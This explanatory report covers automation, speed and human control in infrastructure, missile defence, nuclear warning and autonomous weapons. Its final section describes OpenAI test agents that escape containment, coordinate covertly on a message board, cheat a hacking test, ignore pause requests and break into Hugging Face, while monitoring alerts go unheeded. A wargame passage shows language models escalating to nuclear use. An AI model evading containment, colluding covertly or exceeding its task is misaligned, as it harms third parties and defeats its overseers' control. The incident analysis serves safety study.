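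They expect states to build such agents and aim them at electricity, fuel and water, because threatening to disrupt civilian life is a means of coercion. Small states might also want one as a "dead hand" that retaliates automatically if an enemy destroys the government. Competition would encourage states to deploy these weapons before testing them properly, which makes a loss of control more likely.

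When the paper appeared in June 2025, there was no public evidence that anyone had used a fully autonomous agent of this kind. Dubber and Lazar concede that the weakest capability was completing a mission without human decisions, and that running one AI model across many distant computers would be slow. They answer the objection that autonomous agents break down in unfamiliar conditions by arguing that computer networks follow fixed protocols and are easier to interpret than a battlefield. The worms WannaCry and NotPetya caused more than $14 billion of damage in 2017 without any ability to adapt. Dubber and Lazar also cite thefts of hundreds of gigabytes that were detected too late as evidence that defenders might not notice an AI model copying itself. They don't expect a ban to work, because software leaks and states could not verify compliance.

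These replies make the danger plausible without showing how large it is. The worms show that simple code can do expensive damage to computers, but that is quite different from causing a long blackout across a country. The agent in the paper would also spread gradually, stay inactive for long periods and return after each clean-up. This makes it much more relevant to the premise that nobody can undo the harm than to the premise that people respond too slowly.

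Dubber and Lazar propose limiting the spread of such weapons, developing defensive AI and making infrastructure able to run without its computers. The defensive AI would look for unusual behaviour in control systems and networks, and could lure intruders into an isolated environment where defenders can study them. (A later section covers automatic network defence.) For infrastructure, they want networks split into segments, controls that local staff can work by hand, and paper or other offline copies of essential records. They acknowledge that most of this advice is old and that companies have ignored it because of its cost.

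Staff working by hand restored Ukraine's grid in hours, which supports the case for manual fallback, but manual operation could not have saved Spain's grid in 84 seconds. Grids can use automatic, local defences to stop a fast collapse and leave the slower work of recovery to people. A controller that connects a shunt reactor when it measures high voltage on its own line needs no AI and no outside connection, so an intruder elsewhere in the network has no easy way to disable it.

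Defensive AI could fail in the same way as the Spanish relays. Suppose that 200 power plants install the same detection model, and that it disconnects a plant from the grid whenever it detects a possible intrusion. An unusual but harmless event could then disconnect all 200 at once. Isolating a plant's office computers would be a much safer automatic response than stopping its generators.

In December 2025 the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Australia and several allies published joint principles for using AI in systems that control physical equipment. The agencies want people to remain responsible for safety decisions and operators to be able to carry on if the AI fails. Rob Karas, an official at the US agency CISA, gave a reason for such caution in MeriTalk's *CISA Official* (2026). His team asked an AI to test a web application, and it found a way to run its own commands on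 the system. Three testers with 60 years of combined experience could not work out how it had done so. Karas called for ways to audit what AI does.

### The outages of November 2026

Several large American organisations suffered failures within a week in November 2026, and many people suspected a common cause.

| Date | What failed | Cause given by the organisation or officials |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft's e-mail and office services | A software defect linked to an earlier network upgrade |
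| 13 November | Air traffic communications, which grounded flights nationwide for over four hours | Excess data traffic on old equipment; a site with a newly installed router was one suspected source |
| 16 November | Some JPMorgan Chase banking services | A software bug |
| 17 November | Apple's online services | An internal update |
| 17 November | The National Security Agency's classified network | Maintenance, including a software patch |

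United Airlines and the hotel company Marriott had failures too. *Tech outage wave reaches US government; Trump says all is 'fine'* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley said that if this was a coincidence, it was the greatest in the history of the world. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin called the incidents unrelated, yet he quoted a technology contact who blamed AI. (Mullin used "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, in keeping with President Trump's orders.) *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports the contact's explanation that AI programs repairing their own code had overrun systems built for slower software, but nothing in the published causes supports this.

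T.J. Marlin, the head of a technology company, told the Los Angeles Times (*‘It’s not fine’*, 2026) that pure coincidence across so many critical systems was statistically improbable. Whether he is right depends on how often such failures normally happen. If prominent outages occur independently at an average of two a week, the chance of six or more in any given week is 1.7%, but the chance of at least one such week in a year is 58%. If the average is only one a week, the yearly chance falls to 3%. Karas's team compared internet outages in general with those of the previous 52 weeks and found only slightly more. Public attention probably added to the impression of a wave, since after the first few failures journalists and readers noticed others they would normally have ignored.

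Some of the failures may still have had a common cause. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, attributed the National Security Agency's outage to patches for a flaw found using AI. AI models were finding flaws so quickly that many organisations had to patch old systems in a hurry, and hurried patches cause failures. In that case, many organisations would have acted at once without a plan, and AI would have contributed without attacking anything. Hurried patching does not obviously explain the router or Microsoft's network upgrade, though, and the published causes come mostly from the organisations themselves and from officials who wanted to calm the public.

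The outages also made some people in the US and Britain rush to buy generators and emergency supplies, according to *Wave of global tech outages fuels online cyber-attack conspiracy fears* (2026). A government that also believed the outages were an attack might have ordered banks and airlines to disconnect their networks, causing more disruption than the faults did. Operators have a safer first step if they can return a failed system to its previous version or run it by hand for a while, because either measure helps whether the cause is an attack or a bad update.

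## Missile defence and nuclear warning: what is automated and what is left to people

An air-defence crew may have less than a minute to stop an incoming missile, and armed forces have automated much of that task. A president warned of incoming nuclear missiles has perhaps ten minutes to decide whether to retaliate, and the nuclear powers have left that decision to people. Both machines and people have made fatal errors in air defence, while several false nuclear alarms ended harmlessly because somebody waited.

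### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. Its software classifies each object on the radar and, according to MIT Technology Review, shows operators the results as icons on a screen. In semi-automatic mode a person must approve each launch, while in automatic mode the system fires unless somebody stops it.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries fired at all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted eight successes and one probable success. But the batteries also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three crew members.

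The first was a British Tornado, which the software misclassified as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew had 60 seconds to decide, according to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004). US Central Command blamed a fault in the aircraft's transponder, which answers coded "friend or foe" signals, and said the crew had fired in perceived self-defence and followed the existing rules (Aerospace Daily & Defense Report). Britain's Ministry of Defence found in its 2004 accident summary that the crew's training had not prepared them well for false alarms, and that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed if they had held their fire. A short delay might therefore have saved the aircraft, but it could have killed the crew if the object had been a missile.

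The other aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18. Paul Scharre, who led the group that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, describes the case in his book *Army of None* (2018). The Patriot's computers falsely detected a ballistic missile, and an officer ordered the launchers made ready. He had not ordered anyone to fire, but the battery was in automatic mode and fired as soon as they were ready.

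The Defense Science Board cautioned that the data were often too limited to establish exact causes, but it identified several weaknesses. The identification signals worked very badly, as they had in many exercises. Batteries received little information from other radars, so a crew could be "very much alone". The operating procedure was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

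That procedure suited a heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired few missiles. Friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days of fighting, and two were shot down by mistake. The error rate was low per flight, at one in 20,500, but high per target, because Iraq fired only nine missiles in that period and so two of the eleven targets were friendly. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles, the same two errors would have been among 902 targets. Automatic fire is therefore easiest to justify when real attacks are common, and a crew might sensibly change modes as the ratio of enemy missiles to friendly aircraft changes.

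The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. That could have prevented the F/A-18 launch, but it is less clear that it would have helped in the Tornado's case. If the crew has only the computer's classification, a person can either approve it or override it without evidence. Sixty seconds are more useful if the crew can also see what another radar shows about the object.

### The USS Vincennes, 1988

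On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system could fire automatically, but in this case the captain decided to fire.

The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the captain decided to engage about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after learning of a possible threat. His ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Crew members told him that the aircraft was an F-14 fighter descending towards the ship, but the Aegis recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily and sending a civilian code. Fogarty thought that stress had led the crew to unconsciously distort the data to fit the attack they expected. The captain of a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, had concluded that the aircraft was no threat.

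The crew of the Vincennes had almost four times as long to decide as the Patriot crew, and better data, but nobody checked the reported descent against the instruments in time. The case counts against the idea that a decision is safe because a human makes it. Automatic fire might not have spared the airliner either, because the crew had already labelled it hostile and the system might have acted on that label.

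### How speed entered the American rules

An attack can also leave people too little time by sending many missiles at once. Suppose three missiles flying at 600 metres a second appear together 24 kilometres away, 40 seconds from impact. If an interceptor needs 15 seconds to reach its target, the operator has 25 seconds to decide. An operator who needs 10 seconds to judge each missile can approve only two launches, and the third missile gets through. Armed forces call an attack that overwhelms the defence in this way a saturation attack.

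The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) covers weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. Three senior officials must approve most of these weapons before formal development and again before use. "Operator-supervised" weapons that defend against "time-critical or saturation attacks" are exempt from this review.

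The exemption has several bounds:

- An operator must supervise the weapon. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, classes this as having a human on the loop.
- The weapon may select only objects ("materiel") as targets, not people.
- It must be for local defence, either of an installation with people in it or of a vehicle, ship or aircraft with people aboard.
- Commanders may not use it for other purposes without the senior approval that it skipped.

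Exempt weapons still need ordinary approval, testing and a legal review, and their design must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In effect, the exemption treats a defensive shot as pre-authorised. The justification is strongest when people would die while waiting for permission and the only targets are things flying towards them. The word "materiel" offers less protection than it seems to, because the Tornado, which had two people in it, was presumably a materiel target too.

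The exemption has also grown. The Department of Defense's 2012 version covered only installations and vehicles with people in them. The 2023 version also exempts supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles, even if the attack on them is neither time-critical nor a saturation attack and no lives are at stake. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that the change made it easier to develop an armed robot dog, provided it fires at equipment. A drone that flies deep into enemy territory and then "defends itself" would be hard to distinguish from an offensive weapon.

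Human Rights Watch (2023) criticises the rules more broadly. Officials can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", and a Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. This could mean that the United States had built nothing that needed a review, or that the exemptions covered everything it had. Congress has since included a section headed *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* in its defence act for 2026.

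The directive does not require a human in the loop, as War on the Rocks, a defence journal, points out, although politicians and commentators often cite it as if it did. It also excludes cyber weapons, to which the argument from speed applies best because software can act faster and on more targets than any missile battery.

### False alarms of nuclear attack

Between 1979 and 1983, American and Soviet warning systems reported several nuclear attacks that were not happening.

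| Date | What the system showed | Cause | What exposed the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | A massive Soviet attack, on screens at four American command centres | Data for simulating an attack had entered the live system | Satellites and radars had seen nothing |
| 3 and 6 June 1980 | Missiles approaching the United States, in numbers that kept changing | A faulty chip, worth 46 cents, corrupted routine test messages | The numbers made no sense, and the sensors had seen nothing |
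| 26 September 1983 | Five American missiles heading for the Soviet Union | Soviet satellites mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for launches | An officer doubted the report, and radars later saw nothing |

During a false alarm in 1979, it took about six minutes to establish that no attack was under way. Meanwhile, fighters and the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war had taken off. During another false alarm in June 1980, bomber crews started their engines. These preparations were quick because they could be reversed, whereas a missile can't be called back after launch.

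The minutes were useful because they gave people time to check another source. Suppose a warning system produces one serious false alarm every two years and the chance of a real attack is 1% a year. Only about one alarm in 50 is then genuine. If a separate kind of sensor would falsely show an attack at the same moment only 1% of the time, an alarm confirmed by both is genuine two times in three. With a third independent sensor that has the same error rate, an alarm confirmed by all three is genuine 99.5% of the time.

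These improvements depend on sensor failures being independent of one another. In 1979 four command centres saw the same false attack because one computer system supplied them all, so their agreement was not evidence that the attack was real. Staff discovered this common-mode failure only by checking the satellites and radars directly.

A computer could have made that comparison in seconds, and after 1980 engineers added automatic checks for corrupted messages. The decision made in 1983 is harder to automate. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet duty officer, reported the alert as false before radar could confirm that it was. He reasoned partly that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and the warning system had no way of using that kind of knowledge about war.

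The evidence does not establish that Petrov prevented a nuclear war, although popular accounts credit him with doing so. He had no authority to launch anything, much of the story rests on his own later interviews, and his superiors might have waited for radar confirmation anyway. No real nuclear attack has ever tested the warning systems, so the false alarms show the benefit of waiting but not the harm it could do in a real attack.

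### Launch on warning and forces that can wait

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a nearby submarine may take 15 or less. In that time, the military has to detect the launch, assess it, reach the president and, after a decision, send the order and fire. Robert Gates, a former US Defense Secretary, describes in his memoirs a night when the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, heard that 2,200 missiles were coming. Brzezinski believed the president would have three to seven minutes to decide. He was about to phone the president when he learned in another call that it was a false alarm.

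Launch on warning means firing one's own missiles while the enemy's are still in the air, on the evidence of sensors alone. The argument for it is that missiles in fixed silos are easy targets, so a president who waits may lose them. But the policy also means that people must find any error in the warning before the enemy's missiles would land.

Suppose that in each minute of a false alarm, staff have a 40% chance of discovering the mistake. The chance that they still believe the alarm is about 1 in 36 after seven minutes and less than one in four million after 30. The chances in successive minutes are not really independent, since a crew that has misunderstood something may continue to do so. Even so, staff can remove most of the remaining danger by using the last few minutes before a deadline to keep checking.

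Governments can give themselves more time to decide whether to retaliate by building forces that survive a first strike. An enemy can't easily destroy submarines it can't find, so a country that has them can retaliate hours or days later and doesn't need to act on a warning. Britain relies entirely on this method. Each prime minister writes a letter to the submarine commanders, who open it only if an attack appears to have destroyed the government.

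The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, which became operational in the 1980s, could pass on a launch order after the leaders were dead. Leaders would activate it in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions and the links to the high command failed, a small crew in a bunker could order the surviving missiles to launch. Valery Yarynich, an officer who had worked on the system, argued that it made a hasty launch less likely, because leaders who were sure of retaliation could afford to wait for proof of an attack. Perimeter automated the transmission of a launch order and gave people more time to decide, but it could also malfunction, with only a few isolated officers to stop it.

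The United States keeps the option of launching on warning even though it has many submarines. In 2013 President Obama told the Pentagon to look for ways to rely on it less, in guidance that described a surprise disarming attack as exceedingly unlikely. Supporters of the option argue that an enemy has more reason to strike the silos if it knows the United States won't launch their missiles on warning. They also worry that a first strike might kill the president or cut the links to the submarines, and that better sensors might one day make submarines easier to find. These are stronger reasons to protect communications and settle in advance who takes over if the president is killed than to decide on a launch in seven minutes, because surviving submarines could still destroy the attacker even if the silos were lost.

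### The promise of human control

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time the two countries had said so together. The statement is a political commitment, not a treaty, and there is no means of checking compliance.

American support for it has since become less clear. A month before it, the Biden administration had issued a framework, alongside National Security Memorandum-25, that forbade agencies to use AI to remove a human from steps critical to a president's nuclear decision. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that President Trump's memorandum of June 2026 rescinded and replaced the Biden memorandum and its associated guidance. The defence act for 2025 still contains a statement of policy favouring "positive human actions"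 in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions, which a presidential memorandum cannot repeal because Congress passed it as law.

The Lima wording covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the information behind it. If an AI system interprets the satellite data and drafts the options, a president may have full control of the decision and still base it on a false report, as the captain of the Vincennes did.

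### Flash war

Scharre fears what he calls a "flash war", a military version of the 2010 flash crash. If rival forces both let machines return fire, each machine's reaction could set off the other's, and the fighting could escalate before any leader intervened.

The argument starts from competition, because a force that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't. The Congressional Research Service (2026) mentions the view that the United States may have to build autonomous weapons if its competitors do. Rivals keep their software secret, so nobody can test in advance how two systems will behave when they interact. And nobody has authority over both armies to pause the fighting, as an exchange can pause trading for everyone in its market.

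One of Scharre's examples is a 2011 case on Amazon in which two booksellers' programs set the price of a textbook about flies. One program charged 0.9983 times its rival's price, and the other charged 1.270589 times the first one's. Each rule looked reasonable by itself, but together they raised the price by about 27% a round until it reached $23.7 million. That takes about 57 rounds from a starting price of $35. The programs updated roughly once a day, so a person had weeks to notice.

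Military escalation could compound. If each side answers a blow with one 20% harder, the tenth reply is about six times as strong as the original blow. Leaders have ten days to stop the exchange before that point if replies come once a day, but only ten seconds if they come once a second, even though neither side is more aggressive. If each reply is instead 20% weaker than the last, the exchange fades at any speed. Rules that limit retaliation therefore address the cause of escalation, while a faster telephone line between capitals only helps leaders respond sooner.

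Nobody has publicly documented a flash war, but a small incident in Iraq in 2003 had some features of one. A Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot, believing an enemy system was targeting him, fired a missile at the battery. Each side reacted to the other's equipment. The missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody, and the exchange went no further.

Physical limits make a full-scale flash war less likely than the comparison with markets suggests. Ships take hours to move, launchers run out of missiles, and leaders would still have to decide whether to mobilise an army or use nuclear weapons. A one-minute skirmish that sinks several ships is a more plausible danger. Leaders would then have time to think, but they couldn't undo the deaths the way exchanges cancelled trades in 2010, and they might not know which side's machine had fired first.

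Each military can at least build automatic limits into its own weapons without an agreement with the enemy. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons already requires a weapon to finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, and otherwise to stop or get further instructions. A limit on the number of return shots would work in the same way. But it would leave a ship exposed once it had fired that many, so commanders would be tempted to set the limit high.

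### Crisis games with people and with language models

In 2020 the RAND researcher Yuna Huh Wong and her colleagues tested some of these ideas in a wargame, described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. Players acted out a future confrontation in East Asia in which the United States, its allies and China all had widespread AI and autonomous weapons, and could choose how much autonomy to give their forces.

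The speed of the autonomous systems led to unintended escalation during the game. Players also switched to more automatic modes to show resolve, which is dangerous because it removes the human check at the tensest moment. Wong and her colleagues suggested that machines might be worse than people at recognising an opponent's attempts to de-escalate. They also thought that crewed forces might deter better than uncrewed ones, since attacking them risks killing someone. But this was a single game, and its designers had decided how the imaginary weapons behaved, so it can show how escalation might happen but not how often it would.

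In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London reported a more recent experiment in which three AI models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. The available actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and random accidents sometimes made an action more severe than the one the model had chosen.

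At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in about 95% of the games, but full strategic attacks were rare. No model surrendered or gave in to its opponent, although models sometimes reduced the level of violence. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it was told that the game would end at a fixed turn. That deadline resembles the pressure that launch on warning puts on a president, who must act before a certain moment or lose the chance.

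The 95% is not a forecast, because the models were playing a text game that they may have recognised as fiction, and its rules rewarded winning. There were only 21 games, and no people played the same games for comparison. The deadlines also counted turns, so the study measured the effect of a known ending and did not test what happens when machines act faster than people can follow.

In a study first published in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave national security experts and language models the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The two groups' choices overlapped considerably but differed in systematic ways, and the models' behaviour depended on details of their instructions. An army that used such a model as an adviser would need to test it in many versions of a crisis, since good advice in one version is weak evidence of good advice in another.

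### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over autonomous weapons became public. The Pentagon wanted AI companies to permit any lawful use of their models, and Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the company insisted that its technology was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force. Anthropic accepted other military work, and its models ran on the Pentagon's classified networks and supported operations in Iran. The Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

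An argument about response time reportedly played a part in a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. In February the Washington Post described a meeting at which a Pentagon official asked whether the military could use Claude, Anthropic's model, to help shoot down a nuclear missile heading for the United States. An official claimed that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the Pentagon could call the company and they would work it out. Anthropic said this account was false and that it had agreed to the use of Claude in missile defence.

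The example is a poor test of the disagreement, whoever is right about the meeting. If the military had to telephone a supplier during a missile attack, the delay would be unacceptable, but the two sides could prevent it by agreeing on permitted uses beforehand. Missile defence is also the least controversial use of automatic fire. The Patriot fired automatically, using purpose-built software, long before language models existed. Anthropic's objection was about reliability, which a shortage of time does not improve.

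The June memorandum was partly a response to this quarrel. It urges closer work with AI companies that comply with the Pentagon's demands, according to Freedberg (2026) in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*. It also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive on autonomous weapons. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, says the directive must then be reviewed every year. The 90-day deadline passed in early September, and no new version had become public by the start of December.

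The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing the change. Bloomberg quotes the new version as saying that the speed of future warfare and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". Under the doctrine, humans would move from being in the loop to being on the loop, though it also warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

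This argument extends well beyond missile defence. A ship's crew can't postpone an incoming missile, but an army choosing targets for its own attack can often wait, and it sets much of the pace itself. *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column carried by The Straits Times, questions whether people keep much real control once the time between finding a target and striking it shrinks from hours to minutes or seconds. If software proposes 100 targets an hour to one officer, the officer has 36 seconds for each, less than the Patriot crew had for the Tornado. That shortage of time results from the pace the attacker chose, and more officers or fewer targets would relieve it.

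CSIS accepts that people cannot keep up with the volume of data and wants the military to experiment with autonomy now. But it also wants the directive to cover any software that can select and engage targets, whether or not it is part of a weapon. That change would bring targeting programs under the same reviews as armed drones. Another article in War on the Rocks argues that defence ministries should act before swarms of AI agents enter the chain of command, because the agents can coordinate faster than institutions can investigate them.

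On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his staff to prepare a new Pentagon command for autonomous warfare by October 2027, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a follow-up memo two months later set near-term deadlines.

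### The Geneva conference of November 2026

States have discussed limits on autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. Its members hold a review conference every five years, and the latest met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026.

Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others. A group of government experts had already drafted possible elements of such an agreement. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, an interim count by the campaign itself, suggested wide support.

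But the convention works by consensus, so a few governments can block what the rest want. Its 128 member states could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*).

The supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as other governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China stayed out of both treaties. If they stayed out of this one too, it would do little to prevent flash war, because prevention requires restraint from the states most likely to have large autonomous forces facing each other.

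## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents lasted more than four days. People had weeks of warning beforehand and days to respond, compared with the seconds or minutes that a missile crew or grid operator has, but they still did not prevent the break-in.

The attack began during a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must find a flaw in software and use it to retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI was giving the test to several models with the safeguards of its commercial products switched off. An unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent caused most of the trouble. The agents got past their containment, and many of them looked for help with the test on Hugging Face's servers. Some were unlikely to pass without cheating. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents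 discussed with one another were among those 198.

### Ten weeks from the first message to disclosure

Most of the dates below come from the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Times are in UTC.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note on a shared internal server, asking other agents for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the server; around this time an OpenAI team notices forbidden internet access and messages between agents |
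| 26 June | Agents gain administrator rights on the server |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity overloads the server; OpenAI opens a security incident and takes the server offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
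| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents obtain the first secrets from Hugging Face's production machines |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run their own commands there for the first time |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recorded action against Hugging Face, whose staff have cut network access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity on its own systems |
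| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI starts stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack on Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part in the attack |

### Fewer than three actions a minute

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, according to a company summary reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). The first was at 02:28 on 9 July and the last was at 14:14 on 13 July, just under 108 hours later. The agents therefore averaged about one action every 22 seconds. On 11 July, the busiest day, they carried out 7,677 actions, or about one every 11 seconds.

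A small human team could have matched that average. If a skilled intruder carries out one action a minute, three intruders would exceed it, and nine working eight-hour shifts could do so around the clock. The count of actions is a minimum, because Hugging Face reconstructed it from logs on an outside machine that the agents had used as a base. But even ten times that rate would be slow compared with Knight Capital's faulty software.

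Hugging Face and OpenAI both describe the attack as running at machine speed. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* likewise treats the operator's speed and autonomy as new, and its individual moves as familiar. The figures are better evidence of autonomy than of speed. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the 17,600 actions failed. There were a great many agents, and they kept trying.

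The best evidence on how many agents were involved comes from METR and Redwood Research's investigation, described in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. Within a few hours of the first message on the main board, more than 50 had found it and exchanged over a thousand messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack.

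Agents working in parallel are more likely to find an approach that works than one agent alone. Suppose 50 agents each try a different approach, each with a 5% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 92%, though the real advantage is smaller because agents that run on the same model tend to fail together. Once an agent has posted a successful result on the board, the others can use it. On 10 July one agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that their owners had exposed on the internet, and passed them to the rest. The next day, agents posted the first secrets from Hugging Face's production machines on the board 26 minutes after obtaining them.

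The agents also made decisions within minutes. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI describes an agent that asked the others to wait while it prepared to copy a dataset, and they did. Another agent paused because it recognised that Hugging Face was outside its task. A different agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. The agents coordinated imperfectly, getting in each other's way and sometimes ignoring requests to pause.

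No person could have supervised the agents by reading their messages as they were written. The agents wrote 70,000 messages in about five days, and reading them at ten seconds each would take 194 hours. But the existence of the board was enough to show that something was wrong, and people at OpenAI had known about an earlier version of it since May.

### The delays inside OpenAI

OpenAI's detection was slow at first and then fairly quick. A team noticed messages on the shared server two weeks after the first one appeared. In June the monitoring tool raised its alert only a day after the agents gained administrator rights. The responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the server as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network.

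The main failure on 27 June was therefore the on-call staff's decision to advise that the test could continue, even though they knew that agents were doing something they were not supposed to be able to do. OpenAI's report does not explain this decision. A plausible reason is that a hacking test is meant to produce hacking, so an alert about suspicious network activity looks normal. The staff would have had to judge whether the agents were attacking the right target, which is harder than judging whether they were attacking at all.

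The intrusion at Hugging Face began two weeks after that advice, so a committee that took a week to decide could have stopped the test in time. Stopping it would have helped only if OpenAI had also dealt with the cause before starting again, and the events of early July suggest that it might not have. When the server failed on 4 July, OpenAI took it offline within about a day, cancelled the agents' credentials, fixed the vulnerability they had used and reported it to the software's maker. This was a competent response to a break-in, but it erased the message board only as a side effect, and the agents were back on the internet less than two days after the rebuilt server came online.

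OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for the July response did not know that the board existed or understand why communication between agents mattered. A team had seen signs of the board and of communication between agents in late May, and the responders of 27 June had seen the board too. This information did not reach the people who decided whether to resume testing, just as news of the failed alarms had not reached FirstEnergy's control room in 2003. Escalation at OpenAI took from late May until after 19 July, almost eight weeks, while the agents could pass on a useful discovery within half an hour.

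The delay also left OpenAI with a more dangerous model. The persistent model's training began on 11 June, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, which Willison (2026) compiled from a talk by OpenAI. Its agents could read messages that earlier models had left, and could reach the internet through the same server. OpenAI later found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication became more common during one of the training runs behind this model, because training sometimes rewarded them. If OpenAI had closed the server to agents at the end of May, it would have cut off this route to the internet and prevented the model from learning some of this behaviour.

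### A weekend at Hugging Face

The agents stole the first secrets from Hugging Face early on Saturday 11 July and could run their own commands there by the afternoon. Less than 13 hours later, they had gone from access to a single program on one machine to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. The last recorded action was on Monday, about 58 hours after the first secrets were stolen.

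Hugging Face's systems had detected much of this. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), the IT company noze's summary of Hugging Face's own reconstruction, says that several layers of the security system raised signals, but their severity was not raised as it should have been, and the signals were not connected during the attack. *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents*, by the security company Kaspersky, adds that the defences blocked many attempts over several days and nobody reacted.

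Companies often file blocked attempts as information that needs no reply, because a blocked attempt looks like a success for the defence. That is reasonable when most attackers give up or move on. But when hundreds of agents share their results, a long series of failures is a warning that they are still searching. Nobody had labelled the failures as a warning, just as nobody had labelled Knight Capital's unread e-mails as one.

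According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model that sorts security signals eventually connected them and exposed the intrusion. The company has since made sure that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. If an alert had reached a responder that quickly when the first secrets leaked, the responder would have had eleven and a half hours before the agents ran their first command. But this assumes that the system would have rated the leak as serious, which it had failed to do.

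Cutting the network connection ended the intrusion, although it had already slowed by itself. Many agents' runs stopped early on 12 July, for reasons Wijk and colleagues could not establish. The number of recovered actions fell by half from Saturday to Sunday. Hugging Face may have benefited from a time limit or a fault in OpenAI's tests, unrelated to its defence.

The agents did little damage because their aim was narrow, though they had the access to do much more. They read five datasets related to hacking tests and copied private source code, but Hugging Face found no changes to the models and datasets its customers use. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's reconstruction of the attack, told Fortune that the agent ran every destructive cloud command as a simulation, so nothing was destroyed. Hugging Face could cancel stolen passwords and rebuild machines, but it could not take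 back the copied data.

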